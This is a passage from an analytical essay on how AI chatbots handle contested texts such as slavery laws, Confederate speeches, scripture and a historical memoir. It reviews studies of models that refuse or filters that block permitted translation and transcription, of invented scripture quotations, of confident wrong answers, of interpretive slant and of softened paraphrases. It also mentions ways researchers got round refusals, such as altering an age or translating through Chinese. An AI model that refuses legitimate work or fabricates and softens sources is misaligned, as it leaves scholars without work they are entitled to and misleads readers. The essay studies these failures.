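"The Act bribed commissioners to send people into slavery" has a different fault: it states an interpretation as fact. The Act sets the two amounts without giving a reason. Opponents of the Act made the accusation of bribery at the time, and its defenders replied that a certificate required more paperwork. A chatbot should attribute the accusation to the opponents. It can add in its own voice that the higher fee gave commissioners an incentive, since that follows from the amounts.

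The present tense can also mislead. "Deuteronomy commands" is a normal way to describe an old book, but "US law commands citizens to help capture fugitives" implies that the law is still in force. Congress repealed that law, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, in 1864. Even before then, its legal standing depended on the date and the court. Wisconsin's highest court held it unconstitutional in 1854, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859.

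A faithful account would read: "Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which Congress repealed in 1864, a federal commissioner decided whether to hand over an alleged fugitive, who was not allowed to testify. The commissioner earned ten dollars for handing the person over and five for refusing, a difference that opponents called a bribe."

### Alexander Stephens's "Cornerstone" speech

In March 1861, a few weeks before the American Civil War began, the Confederacy's vice president, Alexander Stephens, spoke in Savannah, Georgia, about its new constitution. He praised several changes, including limits on tariffs and on spending for public works. He then said that slavery had been the immediate cause of the break with the United States. He said the new government's cornerstone was the "great truth" that "the negro is not equal to the white man", and that slavery was the black race's natural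 condition.

A chatbot might summarise the speech this way: "Stephens explained that the Southern states had formed the Confederacy to defend states' rights against an overbearing federal government." Many people later explained secession in these terms, including Stephens himself in a long book he published after the war. The summary wrongly replaces the reason he gave in the speech with this later interpretation. The error is particularly serious here because students often read the speech to find out what Confederate leaders said about their reasons before they lost.

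A better account would be: "Stephens praised the Confederate constitution for limiting tariffs and public spending, but said that slavery was the immediate cause of secession and that the new government rested on the inequality of the races." This attributes the racial claim to Stephens without endorsing it and keeps the economic points he also made in the speech.

The wording of Stephens's speech is less certain than that of a statute, because he spoke without a prepared text and the speech survives through a newspaper report that he later called imperfect. A careful chatbot might mention this if a user wants an exact quotation. The imperfect report is a weak reason to doubt the speech's general sense, since Stephens made the same argument to Virginia's secession convention a month later.

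The speech never had legal force. A user who wants to know what Confederate law said about slavery needs the Confederate constitution, which barred the Confederate Congress from passing any law impairing the right to own slaves.

### Ignorance, invention and slant

A chatbot could give any of these misleading accounts for several reasons. It might lack information about the fees in the 1850 Act, as it might for any other old statute. It might produce a quotation that Stephens never spoke. Or its accounts might be slanted, consistently favouring one reading even though the model could have given another.

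Ignorance often leads to invention, but a model that doesn't know a verse can say so instead. Slant is the hardest of the three to establish. A single wrong answer isn't enough, because a researcher has to show both that the errors lean in one direction and that the model can produce the missing account, for instance when the user words the question differently.

### Misquoted and invented scripture

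The most detailed evidence on invented quotations concerns the Quran and the hadith (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did). In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to cite both sources. Specialists in Islamic studies marked every quotation. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

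| Model | Quran quotations | Correct | Hadith quotations | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Three of Llama's 564 hadith quotations were correct. Retrieval, or looking up relevant passages before answering, raised the adapted Gemma model's score on both sources.

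A verse with a missing word or one wrong vowel mark counted as an error, so the scores alone do not separate slips from inventions. The specialists' corrections make that distinction, because they include the genuine text for each wrong quotation if the specialists could find one. In the data that Mubarak and colleagues reserved for testing, about two-thirds of the wrong quotations had no genuine original, so most of the errors were inventions. That share may be somewhat too high, since the specialists checked hadith against only the six main Sunni collections, and only one person marked each answer.

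The study cannot show slant because nobody recorded whether the invented verses were gentler or harsher than real ones. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (2026) describes a second edition of the exercise, which examines a hadith's text, chain of narrators and claimed source separately. This should help distinguish a made-up saying from a genuine one with the wrong attribution.

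Larger and newer models do much better, at least at recognising errors. In *Visual Sanad*, Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026) made 2,400 images from 100 Quran verses in English translation. Each image showed a verse with a chapter and verse number, and the model had to judge whether they matched. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 false references and rejected only one of the 600 true ones. The older GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the false ones, and it did worst when the number belonged to a neighbouring verse or to one with similar words.

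Several of the smaller open models accepted more than 90% of the false references. They read the numbers correctly but accepted almost every reference, true or false, so they barely distinguished the two. One of them, MiniCPM-V 4.5, gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 74.5% of the images and never answered that it could not tell. Its confident tone would hide this ignorance from an ordinary user. Adding a warning to the instructions led some models to reject more false references, but they mostly rejected more true ones as well.

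*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range among 26 models, from 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash, on multiple-choice questions about the Quran where guessing would score 25%. Some questions asked for a verse beyond the end of a chapter, and the right answer was that no such verse exists. However, choosing the right verse from four options is easier than writing it out from memory.

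Larger models also seem to quote the Bible more accurately. The programmer Ben Kaiser asked models to reproduce passages word for word. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) reports that the large models did well in all six of his tests, the medium-sized ones sometimes paraphrased, and the small ones often mixed translations or made text up. Kaiser's *results with responses* includes an example in which the two larger versions of Llama 3.1 reproduced six verses of Lamentations from the King James translation and the smallest failed.

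Other reports about the Bible are harder to reconcile. According to Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026), the head of the Bible app YouVersion said that the best models misquote the Bible at least 15% of the time, and some up to 60%. Sanger, in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, calls models' quotations "stunningly accurate" and recalls little worse than faulty punctuation and one missing clause. They could both be right if YouVersion counted every wrong comma or borrowed phrase as a misquotation. Nobody can tell how many of the errors changed the meaning without knowing how the company scored the models' answers. Sanger's account can't resolve the disagreement either, because it describes only one user's experience.

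### Whose interpretation?

A model that quotes a verse perfectly may still misstate how a community interprets it. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which accept one another as legitimate but often reach different rulings. For example, they disagree about whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow it, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not, and hold that Muhammad's prayer for an absent king was a privilege unique to him. The statement "Islam permits the prayer" is therefore accurate for only two of the four schools.

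In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish between the four Islamic schools of law. They took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from an encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked each one about every school in English and Arabic, which made 960 items. GPT-4o, the most accurate of six models, was fully correct on 46% of the English items and partly correct on another 38%. In Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia, it was fully correct on only 28%.

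GPT-4o's English scores also varied by school, from 56% for Hanafi rulings to 37% for Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because more Hanafi material is available online. The answer key may also have contributed, because the team knew the Hanafi school best and used that knowledge to correct several entries. The marking method sometimes treated extra relevant information as a fault, which may also have lowered the scores. GPT-4o may simply have learned less about Maliki law, so the gap doesn't show that it prefers Hanafi views.

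The team also told models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. On a smaller set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the time in Arabic but only 20% of the time in English. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% of the answers wrong. A user reading a confident answer from GPT-4o would have had little indication of whether it was correct.

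Abdelaal and colleagues tested for slant more directly. They wrote 800 questions that named no school of Islamic law and offered four options, each the correct ruling in a different school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools' rulings almost equally often. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, whereas an even spread would give 25%. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after a correction for testing 26 models, which is puzzling because a lean as large as GPT-5.1's over 800 questions would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

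The models could reply only with a single letter, so they could not indicate that the schools disagree. The results show which ruling a model picks when forced to choose. In ordinary conversation, it might list all four.

The Book of Jonah raises the same problem in Christian scripture. The prophet is angry that God has spared the city of Nineveh. God asks whether he should not care about its people, and the book ends without Jonah's reply. Elrod (2024), in *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, distinguishes readers who think Jonah is wrong to be angry, readers who explain his anger without justifying it, and a few recent ones who take Jonah's side because Nineveh belonged to Assyria, an empire that oppressed Israel.

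Elrod gave five models from 2023 most of the Book of Jonah and asked them to write a lost fifth chapter. In one of GPT-4 Turbo's versions, Jonah teaches the people of Nineveh, then falls to his knees in tears and asks God to forgive him. Most of the other models also had Jonah undergo a change of heart. Elrod attributes this to training on centuries of commentary that mostly supports this reading of the book.

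This is only weak evidence of slant in reports. Elrod asked for fiction and told the models to reflect their "own spiritual and moral principles". Each model wrote only two chapters, one at each of two randomness settings. God also speaks last in the original, so a sequel in which Jonah gives way is a natural continuation. In a companion task, the models wrote five extra commandments, and Llama 2 wrote one against discrimination on grounds including sexual orientation. A model that writes this when asked to add to the Bible might still list the original ten correctly.

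Elrod found that the models leaned towards progressive Christianity, but a later study, *AI, Apps and Theological Bias*, found the opposite. Researchers working with the Bible Society asked chatbots six questions, half about biblical theology and half about particular verses. Rees Green's *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* quotes one of them: "What does the Bible say about equality between men and women?" Church Times reports that the answers, from both secular and Christian chatbots, had a broadly conservative Evangelical bias. According to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*, the answers regularly treated one way of interpreting scripture as definitive and said little about older or sacramental traditions.

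The Bible Society's study is closer to faithful reporting because its users asked for explanations rather than fiction. But it covered only six questions and four apps, too few to support a general claim about language models. The two studies together suggest that the direction of a slant depends heavily on the task and the product.

The *AI Christian Benchmark*, from the American evangelical network The Gospel Coalition, shows how a test can confuse accuracy with endorsement. The network asked seven AI platforms seven popular questions, and seven Christian scholars marked the answers. A score of 65 or more meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief, and 80 or more meant agreement with the network's own founding documents and historic Protestant creeds. Most of the questions, such as "Did Jesus rise from the dead?", are about what is true. A chatbot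 that accurately described what Christians, Muslims and historians each think could lose marks for it.

"What is the gospel?" is closer to a request for a report, and it had the highest average score, 66. The Gospel Coalition also states that every platform can score 100 if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. If so, ignorance of Christian doctrine did not cause the low scores. The Coalition blames the companies' later training, but it did not compare any model before and after that training.

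A model can also attribute a shared rule to only one community. Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?*, tested models in English and Bengali with more than 2,400 entries on Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism and Islam. The models consistently leaned towards Islam, even on questions that concerned no religion in particular. If a user asks which of these religions forbid lying and a model names only Islam, the answer is correct about Islam but gives a false impression of the other three.

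### Evidence on statutes

Few studies appear to have directly tested how models describe repealed or widely condemned statutes. The closest studies concern ordinary law and older models. Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues, in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), found that GPT-3 had an imperfect memory of the US tax provisions they tested. They then wrote simple artificial statutes, which the model could not have seen in training, and supplied the text with each question. GPT-3 still did poorly, so ignorance of the wording could not explain those errors.

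In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked models about US federal court cases, including who wrote an opinion and when a later court overruled it. The models gave false answers at least 58% of the time and often accepted a user's mistaken premise about the law. The questions about overruled cases are relevant to the 1850 Act because they test whether a model can report that a legal text has lost its force. Current models would probably do much better on both tests.

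Neither study compared condemned laws with uncontroversial ones. If a model misstated the commissioners' fees, these results would make ignorance or misreading a plausible explanation, but they couldn't show whether the model's disapproval of slavery contributed.

### Can an account of a contested text be neutral?

All of this assumes that an account can get a text right. A sceptic could object that every account of a contested text takes a side. The literary theorist Stanley Fish argued in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) that readers create a text's meaning through assumptions they share with their community. On this view, the "plain sense" is just the interpretation of a community that no longer notices its assumptions.

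Verse 4:34 of the Quran tells husbands how to deal with wives whose defiance they fear. Its last step uses an Arabic verb that most translators render as "strike" or "beat". Abdullah Yusuf Ali's well-known translation has "beat them (lightly)", and he put the adverb in brackets because it is not in the Arabic. Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 translation has "go away from them". A chatbot that answers in English has to pick a verb, and no choice will satisfy everyone.

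Even a test of exact citation can mix interpretation into the text. Abtahi and colleagues used a translation that puts the translators' additions in brackets. They removed the brackets but kept the words, so some of their images presented explanatory additions as part of the verse. This was reasonable for checking verse numbers, but a chatbot that did the same for a reader would misreport the wording.

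Still, disagreement about some points doesn't make every point a matter of interpretation. Historians can argue about why Congress chose the two fees, but they agree that the fees were ten dollars and five dollars. Even if this agreement also comes from shared habits of reading, as Fish could answer, the chatbot's users share those habits, so "commissioners earned the same fee either way" would mislead them.

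An accurate account does not have to be neutral in every respect. A chatbot that describes the stoning in Deuteronomy before the rabbis' restrictions gives a different emphasis from one that starts with the restrictions. A critic and a defender of Deuteronomy might each prefer one version and still accept both as accurate. But if the user had asked about the law and its history, they could not both accept a version that left out the stoning or the restrictions.

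When the plain sense of a text is disputed, the chatbot can report the dispute and how widely each reading is held. For Quran 4:34, it could say that most translators and the classical commentators understand the verb as "strike", that many commentators limited how hard a husband may strike, and that some modern translators, including Bakhtiar, reject "strike" as the meaning. Presenting Bakhtiar's reading as the only one would be misleading, as would suggesting that scholars are evenly divided.

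The Gospel Coalition recommends answering questions about a religion from the consensus of its adherents. This works for beliefs that nearly all of them share, but the four Sunni schools have no consensus on the funeral prayer. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, argues that a single fluent answer can make one legitimate opinion look like the only one. Ahmad does not measure how often this happens, but recommends that chatbots name the school behind a ruling and keep commentary separate from scripture.

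A chatbot that names the community behind an interpretation must still choose which communities to include, because a complete list would make most answers unreadable. For the end of Jonah, it could say that God's question goes unanswered, that most Jewish and Christian readers have taken God's side, and that some recent scholars defend Jonah. A specialist might also want to see the readers who explain Jonah's anger without justifying it, but the shorter answer contains nothing false, and the user can ask for other interpretations.

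## Refusing to quote, transcribe or translate a source

A person who asks for a transcription or translation wants the source's own words, or the closest equivalent in another language. Both tasks leave less room for slant than a summary does, but they fail completely if the chatbot produces nothing. This can happen because the model declines or because a safety filter blocks the request.

### How a filter scores a sentence

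Suppose a historian asks Google's Gemini to translate a line in which a prisoner describes a beating. A filter gives the line two scores in each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. One score is for how severe the harm would be, and the other is for the filter's confidence in that assessment. If the scores are too high, the historian gets an error instead of a translation.

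*LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) gives the scores for a request that was blocked in full because of one category, sexual content. That category scored 0.82 for severity and 0.77 for confidence, while no score in the other three categories was above 0.47.

None of these numbers represents who is speaking or why the user supplied the text. A guard's threat and a prisoner's account of it may share most of their words, so a classifier that relies on the words will give them similar scores. Training can encourage this reliance. According to Gligorić and colleagues, researchers typically find examples of harmful text by searching for keywords, then ask people whether each example contains hateful or aggressive language. People can correctly answer "yes" for a court record that quotes a threat, and the classifier then learns to flag such records.

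A filter may also block a text regardless of what the user wants done with it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to moderate posts from the social network Bluesky by answering yes or no. Filters at Microsoft and Google blocked some of the posts, although the researchers only wanted a label for them. The researchers counted each block as a "yes", which made sense for their purpose, but a historian who needs a translation has no similar workaround.

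Models can refuse even without a filter, because developers train them to decline harmful requests. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that Llama 3, a safety-trained model from Meta, declined to translate some toxic text. A version with extra training on translation refused less often in every language the researchers tested. Customers can sometimes loosen a filter's settings, but that does not change what a model has learned to refuse.

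### The gaps in Osman Agha's memoir

Tekgürler's study appears to be the most detailed account of a filter interrupting work on a historical source. The source is the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria in the late seventeenth century. He finished it in 1724, and it survives in a single manuscript. It describes warfare, captivity and some sexual affairs but does not call for violence or hatred against anyone.

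Tekgürler asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir into English one sentence at a time. On the first pass, Gemini returned no translation for 208 of the 755 sentences. Models sometimes fail for no obvious reason, so Tekgürler submitted those 208 again, and Gemini translated 34 of them. That left 174 sentences blocked, or 23% of the total.

The memoir's content explains Gemini's blocks better than its language does. Tekgürler ran the same procedure on a published German translation, and Gemini still blocked 327 of 1,699 sentences (19%) after two passes. If the filter had blocked the original mainly because it was trained on little Ottoman Turkish, an extinct language, most of the blocks should have disappeared in German, which is common online.

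The remaining difference between 23% and 19% is hard to interpret because the Ottoman text covers the story in about half as many sentences as the German one, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain something the filter blocks.

| Category | Blocked Ottoman sentences (174) | Blocked German sentences (327) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
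| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a sentence could trigger several categories. Harassment was the most common category in both languages, although sexual content had a larger share in German.

The reasons for blocking varied with the plot. Sentences blocked for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near the beginning, where Osman Agha's enemies capture him, and near the end, where he escapes across Austria in disguise. Sentences blocked as sexually explicit were mostly in the part about his relationship with a widowed Austrian noblewoman. Blocks for harassment, alone or with hate speech, occurred throughout.

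Only one Ottoman sentence triggered all four categories. In it, Osman Agha describes a beating, a visit to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles, and jail. Nothing in it is sexual. Tekgürler traces the error to the word *kerhâne*, which meant any workplace in Ottoman Turkish but means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the adjustable safety settings off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the filter had blocked a sentence the model could translate.

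Other blocks did not stem from a misunderstood word. In one blocked sentence, the narrator accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears that she is pregnant. The filter gave this sentence a severity score of 0.87 for sexually explicit content. Gemini also blocked a description of Austrian officers shooting some of their own soldiers, who were murdering Muslims. The filter gave this description low severity scores, 0.28 for harassment and 0.36 for hate speech, but its confidence in both ratings was above 60%.

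Even with the adjustable settings off, Gemini refused one passage that describes a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms. It translated the passage once Tekgürler changed her age to twenty. pyVideoTrans' *Gemini Safety Filtering*, a manual for translation software, likewise notes that some filtering remains at the most lenient setting. Few people would object to a strict rule on sexual content about children, but Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl says that someone sexually assaulted her, which a victim might need to tell the police in a foreign country.

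A missing sentence can be harder to notice than a bad translation, which often looks odd. Tekgürler warns that a program may move on to the next sentence after an error. Readers would then get a memoir with much of the violence missing, and could conclude that Osman Agha's captivity was gentler than he says it was, even if Gemini had translated every other sentence perfectly. Comparing the number of sentences in the original and the translation would reveal the problem, but someone would have to think to do it.

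### Quoted hate and quoted falsehoods

Gligorić and colleagues showed in 2024 how often classifiers fail to distinguish use from mention. They studied counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or false posts and often repeat them to do so. One reply in their data begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

In the first test, models had to classify whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the most accurate, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. In the second test, models had to classify whether the texts were themselves hateful or misleading. GPT-4 labelled 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misleading. Some specialised classifiers did far worse, and one built to detect fake news flagged 98% of the replies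 correcting misinformation.

GPT-4 made more errors when replies to misinformation contained quotation marks, even though these should be the clearest sign that the words belong to someone else. It wrongly flagged 25% of replies with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that writers tend to quote word for word when the language is especially harsh. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jews but about 1% of those defending women, so historians of antisemitism would have had more trouble with such a classifier than most other historians.

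The researchers then defined use and mention in GPT-4's instructions, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. Its error rate on the replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. It also detected slightly less of the actual hate speech (78%, down from 80%) and misinformation (90%, down from 92%).

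These were short social media posts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the researchers changed only the instructions, so GPT-4 must already have been able to make the distinction much of the time, and many of its mistakes came from not being asked to make it.

### Interrupted work on archives and laws

In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson of the University of Leeds report that Gemini Advanced similarly stopped digitising a Nazi document partway through, with a message that it could not complete the task. They also describe researchers who wanted a conference poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The AI system flagged "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies" instead.

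Their account doesn't identify the document or show what stopped Gemini. A filter and a technical fault are both plausible, and the vague message is a problem because it doesn't tell the user which one happened. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson want developers to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters.

People who work with legal texts have made similar complaints on Google's developer forum. In *PROHIBITED_CONTENT on legal report*, AD1 wanted to summarise public decisions of EU courts, some of which concern abuse or sexual offences, but Gemini returned an error for some of the decisions. In *Take the context into consideration before saying the content is prohibited*, another user describes the same problem with a section of a US statute that requires an annual report on helping military investigators to prevent child sexual exploitation.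 These individual complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they show that it affects laws and rulings as well as old memoirs.

A video that spread on social media shows ChatGPT's voice mode reading Genesis 1 and 3 aloud but refusing to read Genesis 2. Beliefnet (2026) quotes it as replying, "My guidelines won't let me talk about that." The refusal may have had nothing to do with the chapter's content. Genesis 2 ends with Adam and Eve naked, but they are still naked in Genesis 3, which ChatGPT read.

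### Do newer models still refuse?

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested something close to transcription by telling models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2% of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

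The stated reasons for refusing were often doubtful. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer texts. GPT-5 refused to repeat a page on capital punishment in Indonesia, citing "graphic descriptions of violence". Refusals could also appear suddenly. GPT-5 repeated every page on abortion until September 2025, when it began refusing a fifth of them.

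OpenAI's filter flagged 2.4% of the pages, twice the share that GPT-5 refused, and four-fifths of those flags were for violence. One flagged text mentioned the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT applies this filter to its answers, as Dai and colleagues assume, the filter could keep more text from users than GPT-5's refusals do.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek refused 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Some Chinese filters were still rejecting text in 2026. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) sent up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia to models from six companies. Filters at two of them, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected the largest batches without identifying the paragraph that triggered the rejection.

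The researchers removed paragraphs and tried again until they had traced the blocks to three subjects: a class of Taiwanese frigates, an intellectual purged under Mao, and a Hong Kong activist. The paragraph on the activist also mentioned prostitution, so politics may not explain that block. Only three paragraphs in a thousand triggered blocks, but one was enough to make the whole batch unusable. A historian who uploads an entire archive at once could face the same problem.

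Models now seem very willing to talk about controversial books. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books, half of which had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries. The models refused 30 of the 40,800 questions, or 0.07%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that warnings have replaced refusals. Cautionary language appeared in 45% of answers about the challenged books and 33% of answers about the others. However, the researchers detected warnings by searching for phrases such as "explicit" and "mature content", and the gap was largest for the question about why a book had been challenged. An answer that accurately reported a complaint about explicit content would count as a warning. The study also asked models to discuss books rather than reproduce them, so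 it provides little evidence about quotation or translation.

Some models still refuse some requests to reproduce or rework offensive text. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate social media posts. It refused more often when told to keep the profanity, as a faithful translation requires. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Im, Yuan and Färber asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in milder terms. The models refused disproportionately often when the speech targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology.

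Im and colleagues greatly reduced these refusals by translating the English into Chinese, having the model rewrite the Chinese, and translating the result back. The content stayed much the same, so the refusals must have depended partly on the language. *MultiSlav* (2025) gives an older example, in which "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" could be translated into Polish but triggered a content filter when translated into Czech.

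Over-refusal tests measure how often models decline harmless requests that look dangerous. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (August 2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, from ten public tests. The models refused very few of the harmless requests in the older over-refusal tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

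Newer tests in specialised fields are less encouraging. In *RefusalBench* (2026), leading models refused 20% of legitimate requests about biological research, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused a larger share of the legitimate requests (58%) than of the borderline ones (52%).

None of these over-refusal tests involved quoting, transcribing or translating historical sources, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a model will do these tasks. Refusals to discuss a text have become rare, and GPT-5's low rate suggests that refusals to copy one were falling by 2025. But nobody appears to have repeated Tekgürler's experiment on a 2026 model, so we don't know how often current filters would interrupt work on a memoir like Osman Agha's.

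### The case for refusing

Defenders of refusal can accept that quoting a text does not endorse it. Their argument concerns what people can do with the text afterwards.

Someone who wants to spread a recruitment leaflet in Polish could ask for a translation, delete the attribution and post the result. A filter cannot check the person's reasons, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can pass harmful language off as mention to hide what they intend. OpenAI's rule on transforming content assumes that users who supply a text already have it. That assumption justifies translation less well than summary, because the leaflet's new Polish readers could not have read the original.

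The usual reply is that a refusal barely slows the propagandist, who can use another model or a human translator, but blocks every historian who encounters the same filter from using the source. The strength of this reply depends on the text. A leaflet from 1935 mostly interests students and historians, and the movement behind it may no longer exist. If an armed group published a leaflet last week, it has a current audience, and a fluent translation could attract recruits. A developer could reasonably be stricter about the recent leaflet, though a journalist or a court may need it translated.

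Generating new propaganda is riskier than transcribing old propaganda because a reader could mistake the invented text for a genuine source. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing from before 1918. Prompted with a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one of them produced an antisemitic newspaper column with invented population figures. The models' makers argue that suppressing such output would make the models less useful to historians, but they advise against opening the models to the public without a filter and visible framing.

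Usable instructions are the clearest reason to refuse, since attribution does not make them safer. But they make up only a small part of most sources. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models then stopped refusing in 263 cases. A chatbot that won't translate the bomb recipe in a captured manual can usually still translate the preface, the threats and the appeals for money.

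Slurs hurt readers even in quotation, and Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about when it is acceptable to mention them, especially if an inoffensive alternative exists. A summary can often use such an alternative, but a transcription has to record the exact words. A court deciding whether an attack was racially motivated, for example, may need to know which word the attacker used. A chatbot that masks the word for other readers can offer the full version on request.

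The argument that wrongful refusals are acceptable if they help avoid a disaster is persuasive for hacking tools, where one missed request could do great damage, but much less so for a three-hundred-year-old account of a beating. Anthropic accepted this trade-off for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was so capable at cyberattacks, and it expected the model's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. Teaching GPT-4 the difference between use and mention lowered its detection of real hate speech by about two percentage points, but removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms.

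When a model blocks a request, another model can sometimes answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one set of tests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most were science questions, but the same approach could work for translations, since a historian would usually prefer an older model's translation to none.

If a developer decides that a chatbot must withhold a passage, the chatbot should mark where the passage was and give the reason. A reader of Osman Agha's memoir who saw a note such as "one sentence omitted: sexual content about a minor" would know to consult a printed translation for the rest.

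## Softening a text and leaving things out

Users can see when a chatbot has refused, but a softened account of a text looks like a complete answer. A chatbot can soften a text through its choice of words or by leaving things out.

In his 1543 treatise *On the Jews and Their Lies*, Martin Luther urged rulers to burn synagogues, destroy Jewish homes, confiscate prayer books and forbid rabbis to teach. A chatbot that says "Luther urged rulers to act firmly against Jewish worship" softens his wording. "Luther urged rulers to confiscate prayer books and stop rabbis from teaching" is true but leaves out a claim, his call to burn synagogues. An answer can also leave out a perspective. For example, a chatbot describing the treatise's later readers might mention the Lutheran churches that repudiated it but not the Nazis who promoted it.

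A report makes a text seem gentler than it is when it softens the wording or leaves out a harsh claim. If it leaves out a perspective, it might not misreport any text.

### Paraphrasing offensive sentences

Some of the most direct evidence on how models soften wording comes from Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?* They collected 599 words and phrases, many of them slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web that used them. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, without mentioning tone. It refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the model had almost no difficulty with offensive language.

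The researchers also wanted to know how offensive the paraphrases were. They used a scale with four levels:

1. formal or polite
2. informal, such as harmless slang
3. derogatory, meaning insulting or demeaning to a person or group
4. taboo, meaning obscene or profane language that people generally find highly offensive

Ten native English speakers who had taught or researched linguistics rated a sample of the originals and one paraphrase of each. They did not know which sentences were paraphrases.

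The average shift measures how far the paraphrases moved along this scale. If *c* is the level of the original sentences, and p₁ to pₙ are the levels of their *n* paraphrases, the formula is:

Δ = [(p₁ − c) + (p₂ − c) + … + (pₙ − c)] / n

Suppose the experts rate four sentences as derogatory (level 3) and their paraphrases as 3, 2, 2 and 1. The differences are 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the average shift is −1, or one level milder.

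| Level of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 | 15.6% |

Derogatory sentences fell by almost one level and taboo sentences by almost two. About half of the taboo sentences became merely informal.

Part of this pattern would appear even if GPT-4o-mini had no tendency to soften. A taboo sentence is at the top of the scale, so its paraphrase can only stay there or fall, and the paraphrase of a polite sentence can only stay at the bottom or rise. If the paraphrases had landed on the four levels at random, the average shifts, from polite to taboo, would have been +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Rating errors have a similar effect. If the experts rate a sentence as taboo by mistake, they will probably give its paraphrase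 a lower rating, even if the paraphrase is just as harsh.

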